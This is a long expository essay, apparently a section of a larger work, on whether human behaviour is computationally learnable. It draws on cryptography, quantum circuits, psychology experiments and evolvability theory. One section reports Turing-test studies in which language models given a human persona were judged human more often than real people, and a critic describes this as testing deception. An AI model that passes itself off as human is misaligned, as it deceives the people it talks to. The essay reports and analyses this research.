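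A record of someone's behaviour leaves out nearly all the variables in that person's brain, so physics alone does not guarantee that the record has a simple form. Lin and colleagues expect human drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them more than they resemble random functions. They also mention cryptography, in which people try to defeat pattern-finding. Their expectation about drawings, text and music may well be right, but it concerns what people produce and does not follow from the laws of physics.

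### How much locality helps

A chip is an elaborate artefact, so simple local interactions might still be too weak to produce unpredictable data. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2010) tested this in *Cryptography by Cellular Automata or How Fast Can Complexity Emerge in Nature?* They used *cellular automata*, grids of cells in which each cell's next value depends only on nearby cells. Scientists use them to model physical and biological systems.

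Applebaum and colleagues constructed two-dimensional automata for which each of two tasks is intractable after a single step, for almost all starting configurations. The tasks are recovering the starting values from later ones and predicting some values from others. In the prediction task, the observer sees some of the starting cells and all the cells after the step. These observations contain more bits than the automaton has cells, yet no efficient test can distinguish them from random bits. This holds even though the observer knows the rule for every cell, although the rules may differ from cell to cell. The proof assumes that decoding random linear codes, a problem about noisy linear equations, is hard.

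Such an automaton is a pseudorandom generator. The tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues requires only repeated use of such a generator, so local rules are enough to build a keyed function.

Locality does make the observer's task easier, so an unpredictable device has to be larger or slower, but it doesn't rule one out. If the cells form a line, recovering a possible starting configuration takes only polynomial time. On a two-dimensional grid of n cells, it takes at most about 2^√n steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, whereas trying every configuration takes 2^n. With a constant of 1, the grid would need 128², or 16,384, cells for this attack to take 2^128 steps. The observer can also find, in polynomial time, a starting configuration that leads to the right result in all but a small fraction of cells, though that configuration may look nothing like the real one. Applebaum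 and colleagues also note that a few steps of a cellular automaton are not enough for some cryptographic tasks, such as decryption and digital signatures.

### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Physical systems can be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the sequence begins 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943. An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so even a measurement accurate to within a billionth gives a worthless forecast after about 30 steps.

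This system is still easy to learn. The rule is a quadratic, so three exact examples of a number and its successor determine it. A learner can then predict the next value accurately from a good measurement of the current one. It can also learn the system's long-run statistics, such as that the value is below 0.25 one third of the time from almost every starting point. More computing power would not improve its long-range forecasts, because the measurements don't contain the information needed. The cipher chip's data do contain the information needed, but extracting it takes too much computation.

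Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* for a different obstacle. A system is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after t steps much faster than simulating each step. A standard candidate is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that are all updated at each step by the same rule. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's current value. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that value. Nobody knows a general shortcut for computing the row after a million steps.

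But an irreducible system can still be learnable. Someone who sees the rows can learn the rule almost at once, because each new cell depends on only three cells in the previous row. Three cells have only eight possible patterns, and a random row of 1,000 cells will almost certainly contain all of them, so that row and its successor are enough to work out the rule. Predicting the next row is then trivial.

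How much of the system the learner sees matters more. Wolfram (1986), in *Cryptography with Cellular Automata*, proposed a cipher based on a one-dimensional automaton whose cells form a ring. The observer sees one cell's value at each step, and the starting configuration is the key. According to Applebaum and colleagues, nobody has shown that predicting such a sequence is as hard as any well-studied problem. Still, a rule that is easy to learn from complete rows may be infeasible to use for prediction when the learner sees only one cell.

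Unlearnable data doesn't require irreducibility either. In the tree construction, anyone with the key can quickly compute any output without going through the others, but a learner without the key can't find this shortcut.

Some features of a system can be easy to learn even if others are not. Lin and colleagues give the example of predicting whether someone who touches a liquid will get burnt. The liquid has about 10^23 particles, but its temperature is almost all one needs to know. Similarly, one could easily learn how warm a cipher chip gets in use, though not what it will output. Anyone who claims that physics makes behaviour learnable therefore has to specify which features they mean and explain why those features don't depend on inaccessible details.

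### Shallow quantum circuits

The examples so far have been classical, meaning that an ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently. Quantum systems can hide information even faster. A quantum circuit performs an operation called a *unitary* on *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. The circuit's *depth* is the number of layers of gates applied in sequence. Implementing a truly random unitary on n qubits requires a depth that grows exponentially with n. A *pseudorandom unitary* can be implemented efficiently, yet no efficient quantum experiment can distinguish it from a truly random one.

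In *Random unitaries in extremely low depth* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang proved that very shallow circuits can look random. They divide a line of n qubits into patches slightly longer than log n, then apply two layers of small pseudorandom unitaries, which make the whole circuit look random. The first layer joins the first patch to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. The second layer joins the second patch to the third, the fourth to the fifth, and so on.

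The required depth is a power of log n if the qubits form a line and only neighbours interact. It falls to a power of log log n if any two qubits can interact. Both results depend on the assumption that no quantum algorithm can solve *learning with errors*, another problem about noisy linear equations, in less than exponential time. Much shallower circuits on a line wouldn't be hard to learn, because an efficient algorithm can learn any such circuit whose depth is at most proportional to log n.

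A related result needs no cryptographic assumption but limits how many times the experimenter may use the circuit. For k uses and an error of ε, each patch of an n-qubit system needs log₂(nk²/ε) qubits. With 1,000 qubits, 1,000 uses and ε = 0.01, that is 37 qubits per patch. Doubling the number of qubits in the system adds one qubit to each patch.

Classical reversible circuits can't do this. If an experimenter changes the first bit of the input to a circuit on a line, the effect spreads only a limited distance per layer. With fewer than n/4 layers, at least three quarters of the output bits stay the same, which would hardly ever happen with a random operation. In the quantum circuit, the effect spreads into properties that the experimenter's measurement is unlikely to reveal. The limit on classical circuits doesn't conflict with the one-step automata of Applebaum and colleagues, because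 their observer can't choose the starting configuration.

The result means that some basic properties of a quantum system can be infeasible to learn, even if the system is simple and local. The properties listed in the *Science* abstract are how long the system has been evolving, which parts can influence which others, and its phase of matter. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang give the example of a system that may or may not contain weak long-range connections. An experimenter who can only run the system forwards cannot efficiently tell whether it contains them, because it looks random either way. An experimenter who can also run it backwards can easily tell, by disturbing one part between the forward and backward runs and checking whether a distant part has changed. As with the cellular automata, the difficulty depends on the observer's access as well as on the system.

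Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* that, for many kinds of phase, the time needed to recognise the phase can grow exponentially with the distance over which parts of the system are correlated. This holds even if the system has any of a broad class of discrete symmetries. They found similar hardness for classical phases. Continuous symmetries and time-reversal symmetry are different, because earlier work showed that circuits with these symmetries can't look random at such low depth.

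The theorem is also a worst-case result. Schuster, Kufel and colleagues note that familiar phases, such as liquids, solids and magnets, are easy to recognise. Their hard states belong to Hamiltonians whose terms involve more qubits as the correlations get longer. It is not known whether phases can be as hard to recognise when each term involves a fixed number of qubits, as in the low-order Hamiltonians of Lin and colleagues. Schuster, Kufel and colleagues also ask which physical properties, if not symmetries, guarantee that a phase is easy to recognise, and nobody has a general answer.

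### If efficient physical processes are quantum

Step 2 of the intuitive argument about brains was that an efficient sampler can reproduce any physical process of bounded size and duration. If some of these processes are essentially quantum, the sampler may have to be a quantum computer. This makes step 4, the claim that efficient learners can learn whatever efficient samplers produce, no easier to defend. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang show that measuring the qubits of a shallow quantum circuit can produce pseudorandom data in the form of ordinary bit strings. The distribution of these strings is far from uniform, yet no efficient observer can tell them from coin flips.

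If the learner has a quantum computer too, it can break ciphers based on factoring, such as RSA. But no one knows an efficient quantum method for solving the learning with errors problem, so the learner would still fail on data from a chip whose cipher relies on that problem.

The positive results would also need new proofs for quantum samplers. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner finds random bits that would have made a sampler produce the observed data. A quantum sampler's randomness can arise from measurement, so there may be no list of random bits to find. Even if one-way functions didn't exist, their theorem would not by itself show that data from quantum samplers are learnable.

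The classical results apply unchanged to human behaviour unless quantum effects in the brain influence what people do in ways that an ordinary computer can't efficiently reproduce.

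## What human brains can and do produce

If one-way functions exist, physics allows a brain to produce data that no efficient learner can predict. The brain would have to store a secret and combine it with each new situation in a suitable way. People can do something close to this in their heads within seconds, though few have a reason to.

### Passwords computed in the head

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, designed a way of logging in to websites that requires only memory and simple addition. The user memorises a random digit for each of n pictures. To log in, the user sees a *challenge* made up of fourteen of these pictures, the first ten of them numbered 0 to 9, and computes a one-digit response:

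1. Add the digits for the last four pictures' first two, and keep only the final digit of the sum.
2. Find the numbered picture that has this number.
3. Add its digit to the digits for the last two pictures, and again keep only the final digit.

In one of their examples, the pictures for step 1 are lightning, with the digit 9, and a dog, with the digit 3. They add up to 12, and the last digit is 2, so the user looks at picture number 2, whose digit is 7. The last two pictures have the digits 4 and 5, and 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, so the response is 6. Ten such challenges give a ten-digit password. Blocki memorised the digits for 100 pictures in about two hours and took 7.5 seconds on average to compute a response.

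An attacker may know the rule, all the challenges and many past responses. Only the memorised digits are secret. There are 10^100 ways to assign digits to 100 pictures, and each response rules out about nine in ten of the assignments unrelated to the right one. Somewhat more than 100 responses are therefore enough to rule out nearly all of these, and a few hundred should determine every digit.

Blocki and colleagues conjecture that efficient attackers need more responses, at least about n^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 pictures. They prove a bound of this kind for attackers that use only estimated averages over the data, which covers most standard learning methods. The main exception is solving linear equations. An attacker can get such equations by picking two pictures, keeping only the challenges that use them in step 1, and guessing which numbered picture they point to. Each remaining response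 is then a plain sum of three unknown digits. But only about one challenge in n² uses a given pair this way, and the attacker needs about n equations, so this takes about n³ responses, or a million for 100 pictures.

Blocki and colleagues prove that an attacker who can predict responses noticeably better than one time in ten, by any method, can also efficiently recover an assignment of digits that matches the secret one better than chance.

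They also tested the scheme with a general-purpose constraint solver, giving it two and a half days per attempt on an ordinary desktop computer. The table shows how long the solver took to find the secret.

| Pictures memorised | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 30 | not solved | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 50 | not tried | not solved | 7 hours |
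| 100 | not tried | not tried | not solved |

Better software and hardware would probably solve more of these cases. Blocki and colleagues themselves describe an attack that they think may be feasible for 100 pictures. It would take about 10,000 responses and 10^16 steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A user would need about 21 hours to compute that many responses.

The scheme is also weaker than a pseudorandom function in principle. For any fixed version of the rule, an efficient attacker succeeds once it has seen enough responses, because the number it needs is a fixed power of n. What the scheme offers is a secret that can outlast its owner. A version that adds up more digits raises the conjectured requirement to n^6, or 10^12 responses for 100 pictures. It takes 33 mental operations instead of nine, so at Blocki's speed each response would take about 28 seconds, and producing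 10^12 of them would take more than 800,000 years. (The formula describes growth in n, so it is only a rough guide for a particular number of pictures.)

With pen, paper and enough time, people can compute a pseudorandom function. Naor and Reingold's function, for example, requires only multiplication and remainders, though with numbers hundreds of digits long. If one-way functions exist, people can therefore produce some behaviour that no efficient learner can predict.

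### Secrets that people cannot report

Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), describe a way to stop a learner from getting a secret by asking people about it. A computer game plants a password in a player's brain through *implicit learning*, in which people learn a pattern without consciously knowing what it is. Owano (2012), in *Neuroscience joins cryptography*, compares this to riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. The method is meant to protect users from coercion, since nobody can force them to reveal what they don't consciously know.

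The technique shows that hidden state can affect a person's behaviour even when neither introspection nor interviews can reveal it. It does not show that this state makes behaviour hard to learn, because a planted password is a stored pattern and does not scramble a person's responses to new situations. A learner whose records included the training game could also look for the pattern there.

### Guerzhoy's objections to the argument from algorithms

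People can follow instructions, so a defender of van Rooij and colleagues might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose outputs are unlearnable. Guerzhoy anticipates this argument and gives several reasons to doubt it.

Human working memory is small, so it is not obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their minds. But producing unpredictable output doesn't require much working memory. Blocki and colleagues designed their scheme so that the user never has to hold more than three items in mind at once. The secret, a digit for each picture, is stored in long-term memory. For 100 pictures it amounts to about 332 bits, more than many cryptographic keys.

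Guerzhoy also points out that people often use pen and paper for longer calculations, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. In the password scheme, a user who wrote down every digit they recalled would reveal five digits per challenge, so an observer would know all 100 after roughly a hundred challenges. This is a good reply when the learner can see the written steps. It does not help with steps that people carry out silently, which a record of their behavior usually omits.

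Guerzhoy also argues that the algorithms people follow may be well known. If the training data contain computer code for them, a learner could find the code and run it. This seems right for long division, recipes and tax forms, where the procedure and the inputs determine the result. But it doesn't help when the procedure uses a secret. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, as Blocki and colleagues do, so the security comes entirely from the key.

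Guerzhoy's last example is a person who encrypts messages with a *one-time pad*, a key made of random digits that is as long as the message and used only once. To encrypt 4, 7, 1 with the pad 9, 5, 8, the person adds each pair of digits and keeps the last digit of each sum, which gives 3, 2, 9. Nobody can predict the result without the pad, but Guerzhoy does not consider this a natural or interesting learning problem, because someone has deliberately removed the pad from the data.

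Another reason the one-time pad is a poor test of learnability is that its output is uniformly random to anyone without the pad, even with unlimited computing power. A learner that gives each digit a probability of one in ten therefore does as well as possible. The password scheme is a better test because the same 100 digits determine every response, and the data eventually contain enough information to find them.

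The user's secret would be missing from the data without anyone removing it, because people keep passwords to themselves and no ordinary record of behaviour would include them. The example is enough to refute the claim that efficient learners can learn everything people might do. But we can infer little from it about everyday behaviour, because almost nobody computes passwords this way. A repaired proof would therefore still need a more natural example.

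### Trying to be random

People could also be hard to predict if they could behave randomly at will. Blocki and colleagues deliberately avoided relying on this. An earlier login scheme by Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum asked users to add up the digits at secret positions in a list and occasionally give a random digit instead. The scheme resembles the noisy parity machine described earlier, and its security depends on the random answers. Blocki and colleagues warn that the secret positions could be easy to find when people supply the noise, and they cite research going back to 1972 showing that people are bad at producing random sequences.

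People who try to produce random sequences often avoid repetition. If someone imitating coin flips switches between heads and tails 60 per cent of the time, a predictor that always guesses a switch will be right 60 per cent of the time. A predictor that looks for longer patterns may do better.

Animals can become much less predictable when they lose rewards by being predictable. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats choose repeatedly between a left and a right port. A computer predicted each choice from the rat's earlier ones, and the rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong. A rat that chose at random would therefore be rewarded half the time.

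They used three prediction programs. The weakest looked for a bias towards one side after particular recent choices and rewards, and acted only if the bias was large enough. The next used the same method without that threshold. The strongest used *boosting*, a machine learning method that combines many weak patterns into one prediction.

In their first session against the weakest program, the rats earned rewards on 41.6 per cent of trials, so the program predicted about 58 per cent of their choices. Some rats later earned rewards on up to 60 per cent of trials, more than they would have earned by choosing randomly, which suggests they had worked out something about how the program made its predictions.

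When Tervo and colleagues tested the strongest program on choices that rats had made against the weakest one, it predicted about 69 per cent of them. But rats that played against the strongest program changed their behaviour. It predicted about 52 per cent of their choices, so they earned rewards on about 48 per cent of trials. A learner's accuracy on past records can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy against someone who gains by defeating it.

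To find out whether these rats were still using a strategy, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the task so that the sequence left-left-right, or its mirror image, always earned a reward. Choosing at random would earn a reward on about 16 per cent of trials, and repeating the sequence perfectly would earn one on 33 per cent. By the third session, rats that had faced the middle program were rewarded on about 24 per cent of trials. Those that had faced the strongest program were rewarded on only 14.5 per cent, which suggests that they had stopped learning from the results of their choices.

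A drug that silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in modelling the environment, made rats facing the middle program less predictable, which raised their rewards from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent. It had no detectable effect on rats facing the strongest program. Together these results are good evidence that rats have a distinct, nearly random way of choosing.

The experiment doesn't show where the randomness in the choices comes from. Tervo and colleagues say that no experiment can prove a process truly random, and that an imperfect pseudorandom generator in the brain might explain the small shortfall from 50 per cent. So the choices could be noise or the product of a hidden rule. The experiment also tested only a few predictors, and transformers have learned to predict pseudorandom sequences that had passed much more demanding tests.

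*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that people playing a competitive game also tended to choose more randomly after a loss. The stronger this tendency was, the worse they performed against both simulated and real opponents. The paper suggests that random choice may still be a safe fallback against an opponent strong enough to predict a player's strategy. Even in competition, where unpredictability is most useful, people and rats often behave in patterned ways.

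### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of how well a machine can learn human choices, reported in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. The tasks included gambling games, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what participants chose, and called the result Centaur. They kept most of the model fixed and added a trainable part only 0.15 per cent of its size. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

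Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower values are better, and guessing between two equally likely options gives 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) p of 64 per cent for Centaur, 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one experiment.

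It also did well on experiments that differed from its training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options, where the closest training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

These results matter more for learnability than the main one because they show that Centaur learned regularities that carry over from one task to another. The last test also shows that this transfer is limited, since a score of 1.65 means that Centaur typically gave only 19 per cent probability to the answer a person chose.

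Centaur can both predict and imitate people. When Binz and colleagues had it play a gambling game, feeding its own choices back to it, it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever has been rewarded and some do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety.

Centaur also reproduced a human weakness in one study, where participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. The participants were less accurate about the artificial agent. Centaur, put in their place, was right 64 per cent of the time about people but only 35 per cent of the time about the agent.

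Critics have questioned what a model like this explains. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a paper on the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science, cites both Centaur and a critique titled "Centaur: A model without a theory". This objection matters to psychologists who want to know how the mind works, but it does not affect learnability, which requires only that a learner can predict.

The choice of data is a more serious limitation. Each participant made about 180 choices on average, usually from a short list of options, in tasks that researchers had designed to reveal regularities. Centaur also started from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it learned from much more than the 10.7 million choices. Its success is strong evidence that efficient learners can pick up much of what people have in common, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what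 one person will do over months of ordinary life.

### Passing as human in conversation

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human, measures imitation instead of prediction. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had a judge in each game exchange text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as the judge and as the person the judge messaged. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

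Some of the AI systems received only brief instructions. Others also received instructions to adopt the *persona* of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
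| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% |

Because the five-minute games were short, typically containing only eight messages, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games. They also replaced GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Even with the extra time, judges could not reliably tell the person from GPT-5 or LLaMa.

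*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, arguing that such instructions test a system's skill at deception instead of its natural ability to converse like a human. It adds that the best possible score is 50 per cent, since a machine should never seem more human than people do.

The second criticism has a precise counterpart in the theory of indistinguishability. A score of 73 per cent means that judges could detect a difference between GPT-4.5's messages and people's but misinterpreted it. A judge who always chose the partner who seemed *less* human would have found the real person 73 per cent of the time. By this standard LLaMa, at 56 per cent, was the better imitator, although its score combines 45 per cent among the undergraduates with 65 per cent among the online participants.

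The persona also makes every copy of the model play much the same character, whereas people vary. A judge couldn't see this in a single game, but one who read twenty transcripts together might notice that they all seemed to come from introverted young people who liked slang.

The judges were also not very demanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games. Few said something strange or tried to override the system's instructions, though judges were most accurate when they did. They didn't know the people they talked to, so they couldn't ask about shared memories. The experiment shows that a machine trained on human data can pass as *some* human to untrained judges in a short conversation, but it doesn't show that the machine can predict a particular person.

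### How much of behaviour could be unlearnable

If one-way functions exist, one person with a secret and a suitable procedure is enough to make some human behaviour unlearnable. For behaviour in a typical situation to be unlearnable, a large part of everyday life would need to contain hidden structure of this kind.

Suppose that someone uses the password scheme to log in five times a day, computing ten digits each time, and makes 5,000 responses a day to situations of all kinds. The 50 password digits are then 1 per cent of the total. Suppose also that a learner predicts 80 per cent of the other responses correctly and can only guess the digits, which gives it 10 per cent accuracy on those. Its overall accuracy is

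0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 10% = 79.3%.

A learner that knew the secret would reach 80.2 per cent, 0.9 percentage points higher than one that didn't. That difference would be hard to notice in most studies of behaviour.

Yet with 100 pictures there are about 4 × 10^27 possible challenges, and the learner would get nine tenths of them wrong. Van Rooij and colleagues would call any system a decoy if it is wrong in exponentially many situations, and this learner might well qualify. But nearly all of these challenges will never occur, so counting every possible one exaggerates the failure.

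The secret would reduce the learner's overall accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent only if two in seven responses depended on it. That is about 1,430 digits a day, or three hours of mental arithmetic at Blocki's speed. Deliberate calculation with a secret therefore can't make a large share of a person's responses unlearnable in ordinary life. Rare responses can still be important, since a few digits may control access to all of someone's money.

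Brains might still do something similar without their owners' knowledge. Centaur's results limit this possibility only loosely. If a choice between two options looks like a fair coin flip to every efficient learner, its negative log-likelihood averages at least 0.69, and the average is higher for a choice among more equally likely options. Since Centaur's average was 0.44, at most 0.44/0.69, or about 63 per cent, of the choices it was tested on can have been of this kind. Some of the remaining uncertainty must come from noise, and some from regularities that a better model would find, so the true share could be far smaller or zero.

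For the unlearnable share to come near that limit, the brain would need a mechanism that combines stored information with each situation as thoroughly as a cipher does. None of these experiments has found one. People also fail to produce random sequences when they try, which suggests that if such a mechanism exists, they can't easily use it at will.

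## What an evolutionary origin implies

If human brains contain a mechanism that scrambles information like a cipher, evolution produced it. Natural selection searches crudely: it only tries small variations and keeps those that do well. A learner could search the same way, so perhaps it could learn whatever evolution can produce. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, made this idea precise by describing evolution as a restricted form of learning from examples.

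### Evolution as a learning algorithm

In Valiant's model, an organism meets conditions described by n on/off variables, such as whether a cell is making a certain protein. The *ideal function* f gives the best response to each combination x of these variables, either +1 or −1, which might mean making or not making another protein. The organism's genome encodes a function r, which gives its actual response. The organism's *performance* is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the conditions it meets, which follow a distribution D. Performance is 1 if the organism always responds in the best way, 0 if it does so half the time, and −1 if it never does.

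Each generation has four steps:

1. The current genome gives rise to a limited number of variants.
2. Each variant goes through a limited number of experiences drawn from D. Its average score is an estimate of its performance.
3. A variant counts as beneficial if it scores higher than the current genome by at least a tolerance t, and as neutral if its score is within t of the current one.
4. One of the beneficial variants becomes the next genome. If there are none, a neutral one does.

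A class of functions is *evolvable* over D if some scheme of this kind reaches performance above 1 − ε, with probability above 1 − ε, for every ideal function in the class and from every starting genome. The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε.

Suppose that the best response is +1 only when the first three of many variables are all on, and that all combinations are equally common. The organism starts by always responding +1, and a mutation can add or remove one condition. The table shows a path that selection could take, which adds a useless condition and later removes it.

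| The organism responds +1 when these are on | Performance |
|---|---|
| no conditions (always +1) | −0.75 |
| x₄ | 0 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.875 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 |

Valiant proves that all functions of this type, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when all combinations are equally common. For 100 variables and ε = 0.1, his proof gives bounds of about 700 generations and 10^18 experiences per variant, up to constant factors. A learner that can examine individual examples needs only about 1,500 to do equally well. Evolution needs more because selection depends only on a variant's total score, not on which responses were right.

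### Correlation queries and parity functions

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that an efficient learner can learn from *correlation queries* (Kanade 2011, *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*). The learner chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of φ(x) × f(x) over D, to within some tolerance, but never sees an example. This is a restricted form of *statistical-query learning*, which lets the learner ask for estimated averages of any efficiently computable property of the examples, such as how often x₁ is on, regardless of the right response.

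One direction of the theorem is straightforward, because the performance of a variant is its correlation with f. For the other direction, Feldman turned a learner's queries into mutations. A mutation mixes a little of φ into the organism's responses, and it is beneficial only if φ correlates well enough with f. Whether the mutation spreads therefore answers the query, and the genome can store the answer to guide later mutations. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* cautions that this general construction may need very complex genomes, while the slow chemistry of cells favours simple ones.

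*Parity functions*, which depend on whether the number of "on" variables in some unknown subset is odd or even, are not evolvable when all combinations are equally common. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all combinations, so an organism that has 49 of the 50 relevant variables right performs no better than one that guesses. Small changes don't improve its performance until it has the whole subset right.

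More elaborate organisms can't avoid this. The squares of a function's correlations with all 2^n parity functions add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.001 with at most a million of them. For 100 variables there are about 10^30 parity functions. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a random target, a search that made a trillion queries would almost certainly receive the answer "zero" every time. Yet someone who sees slightly more than 100 individual examples, without errors, can usually find the subset of variables that defines the target by solving linear equations. Evolvability is therefore a stronger condition than learnability. Valiant acknowledges that parity functions may seem unnatural in biology, and points out that the theory predicts this.

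### Repeating the search on a record of behaviour

These results lead to an argument that human behaviour is learnable. Suppose selection rewarded particular responses and people now give them. An observer could repeat the evolutionary search on a computer, scoring each candidate program by how often it agrees with people's recorded responses. If the function from situations to rewarded responses belongs to a known evolvable class, the search will find a good predictor in polynomial time. If people depart from the rewarded response in one situation in a thousand, each program's correlation with their responses changes by at most 0.002, and the search still works if its tolerance is larger than that.

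Conversely, selection could not efficiently reach an arbitrary keyed function as its target, even if the organism's experiences contained all the information needed to identify it. Kanade illustrates this with a class in which half of the organism's experiences are special situations where the right responses encode, bit by bit, a list of examples of a hidden function. In the other half, the organism has to compute that function. A mutation-generating process with unlimited computing power could work out the function once the organism had evolved the right responses to the special situations. If an efficient process could do the same, arbitrary small circuits would be efficiently learnable, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

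Real evolution may be more powerful than the model. Valiant conjectures that it still could not go beyond what an efficient learner can learn from examples, which would be enough for the argument.

Even if that conjecture is true, the fact that human brains evolved does not show that human behaviour belongs to a rich evolvable class. Evolvability is a property of classes of functions, but history provides only one human species. Any single function forms an evolvable class by itself, since a scheme could include a mutation that leads straight to it. The classes that theorists have proved evolvable are also far simpler than human behaviour. Feldman later showed that even conjunctions are not evolvable if the scheme has to work for every distribution of conditions.

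The theorem also concerns the function that selection rewards, which may differ from what the organism does. Selection has little effect on responses that don't affect survival or reproduction, such as which tune someone hums, so neutral mutations can change them freely. An organism that performs almost perfectly in the conditions its ancestors met may do anything in conditions they never met. People now spend much of their time on things their distant ancestors never did, such as reading, driving and answering messages.

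Evolution can also use the results of one stage as inputs to the next. Each stage may be easy for selection to produce, but an observer sees only the final responses and may be unable to reconstruct the stages.

### A shared design with individual keys

In Valiant's basic model, a single genome represents the whole population and always encodes the same responses. Real individuals differ because of chance events in development and what happens to them later. This allows for a kind of unlearnable behaviour that published work on evolvability doesn't appear to discuss.

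A hypothetical genome codes for a process that randomly sets 128 switches in each brain during development, and a circuit that uses these settings as the key to a pseudorandom function it applies to certain situations. If every setting is equally good for survival, selection has to produce only the general design, without finding any individual's settings. Predicting how an individual responds to those situations requires finding that individual's settings or something equivalent, and knowing the entire genome would not help find them.

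This is compatible with Feldman's theorem, which applies when selection favors agreement with a fixed function. Here, fitness does not depend on which of 2^128 functions an individual computes. Evolution might easily reach the design even though none of those functions is learnable.

Biology has processes similar to the first component. When certain immune cells develop, they cut and rejoin segments of their DNA partly at random, so each person has a collection of antibodies that the inherited genome does not specify. The second component is more doubtful. Biologists know of no circuit that uses random developmental settings as a cryptographic key for behaviour, and evolving one would require a series of intermediate forms that were useful or at least harmless. The possibility of such a key means that an evolutionary origin alone doesn't prove learnability, but it isn't evidence that people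 have one.

### If producing language users were intractable

Guerzhoy makes a different argument from evolution, directed at people who believe both that humans are physical systems and that human-level language is computationally out of reach. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is an intractable problem on the assumption that P ≠ NP, there are two possibilities:

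- P = NP, so the problem is tractable after all.
- Something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to accept the alternative, since such doubt is unusual but not unheard of among theorists. A sceptic who treats P ≠ NP as obvious may therefore be assuming too much.

The argument reasonably challenges the view that no feasible process could produce a language user, but it is weaker against the claim that language use is unlearnable. Factories can make millions of unlearnable cipher chips without any exponentially unlikely event, and this doesn't suggest that P = NP. A third possibility is therefore that evolution can produce language users efficiently but a learner can't efficiently reconstruct them from what they say.

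P = NP would also be a drastic way to resolve the dilemma, because one-way functions could not exist. Human behaviour would then be learnable on average, but for a reason unrelated to evolution.

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three proposals for how people can think efficiently, including one that evolution has equipped people with a toolbox of simple rules suited to their environment. They argue that each proposal moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which would have to find the right rules.

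Evolution only had to find rules that worked tolerably well in the environments that actually occurred. A general search problem can be intractable even if many of its instances have adequate solutions that are easy to find. So although the objection is a good one against assuming that evolution finds the best rules for an arbitrary environment, it doesn't show that evolution did anything intractable, and the first half of the dilemma may not arise.

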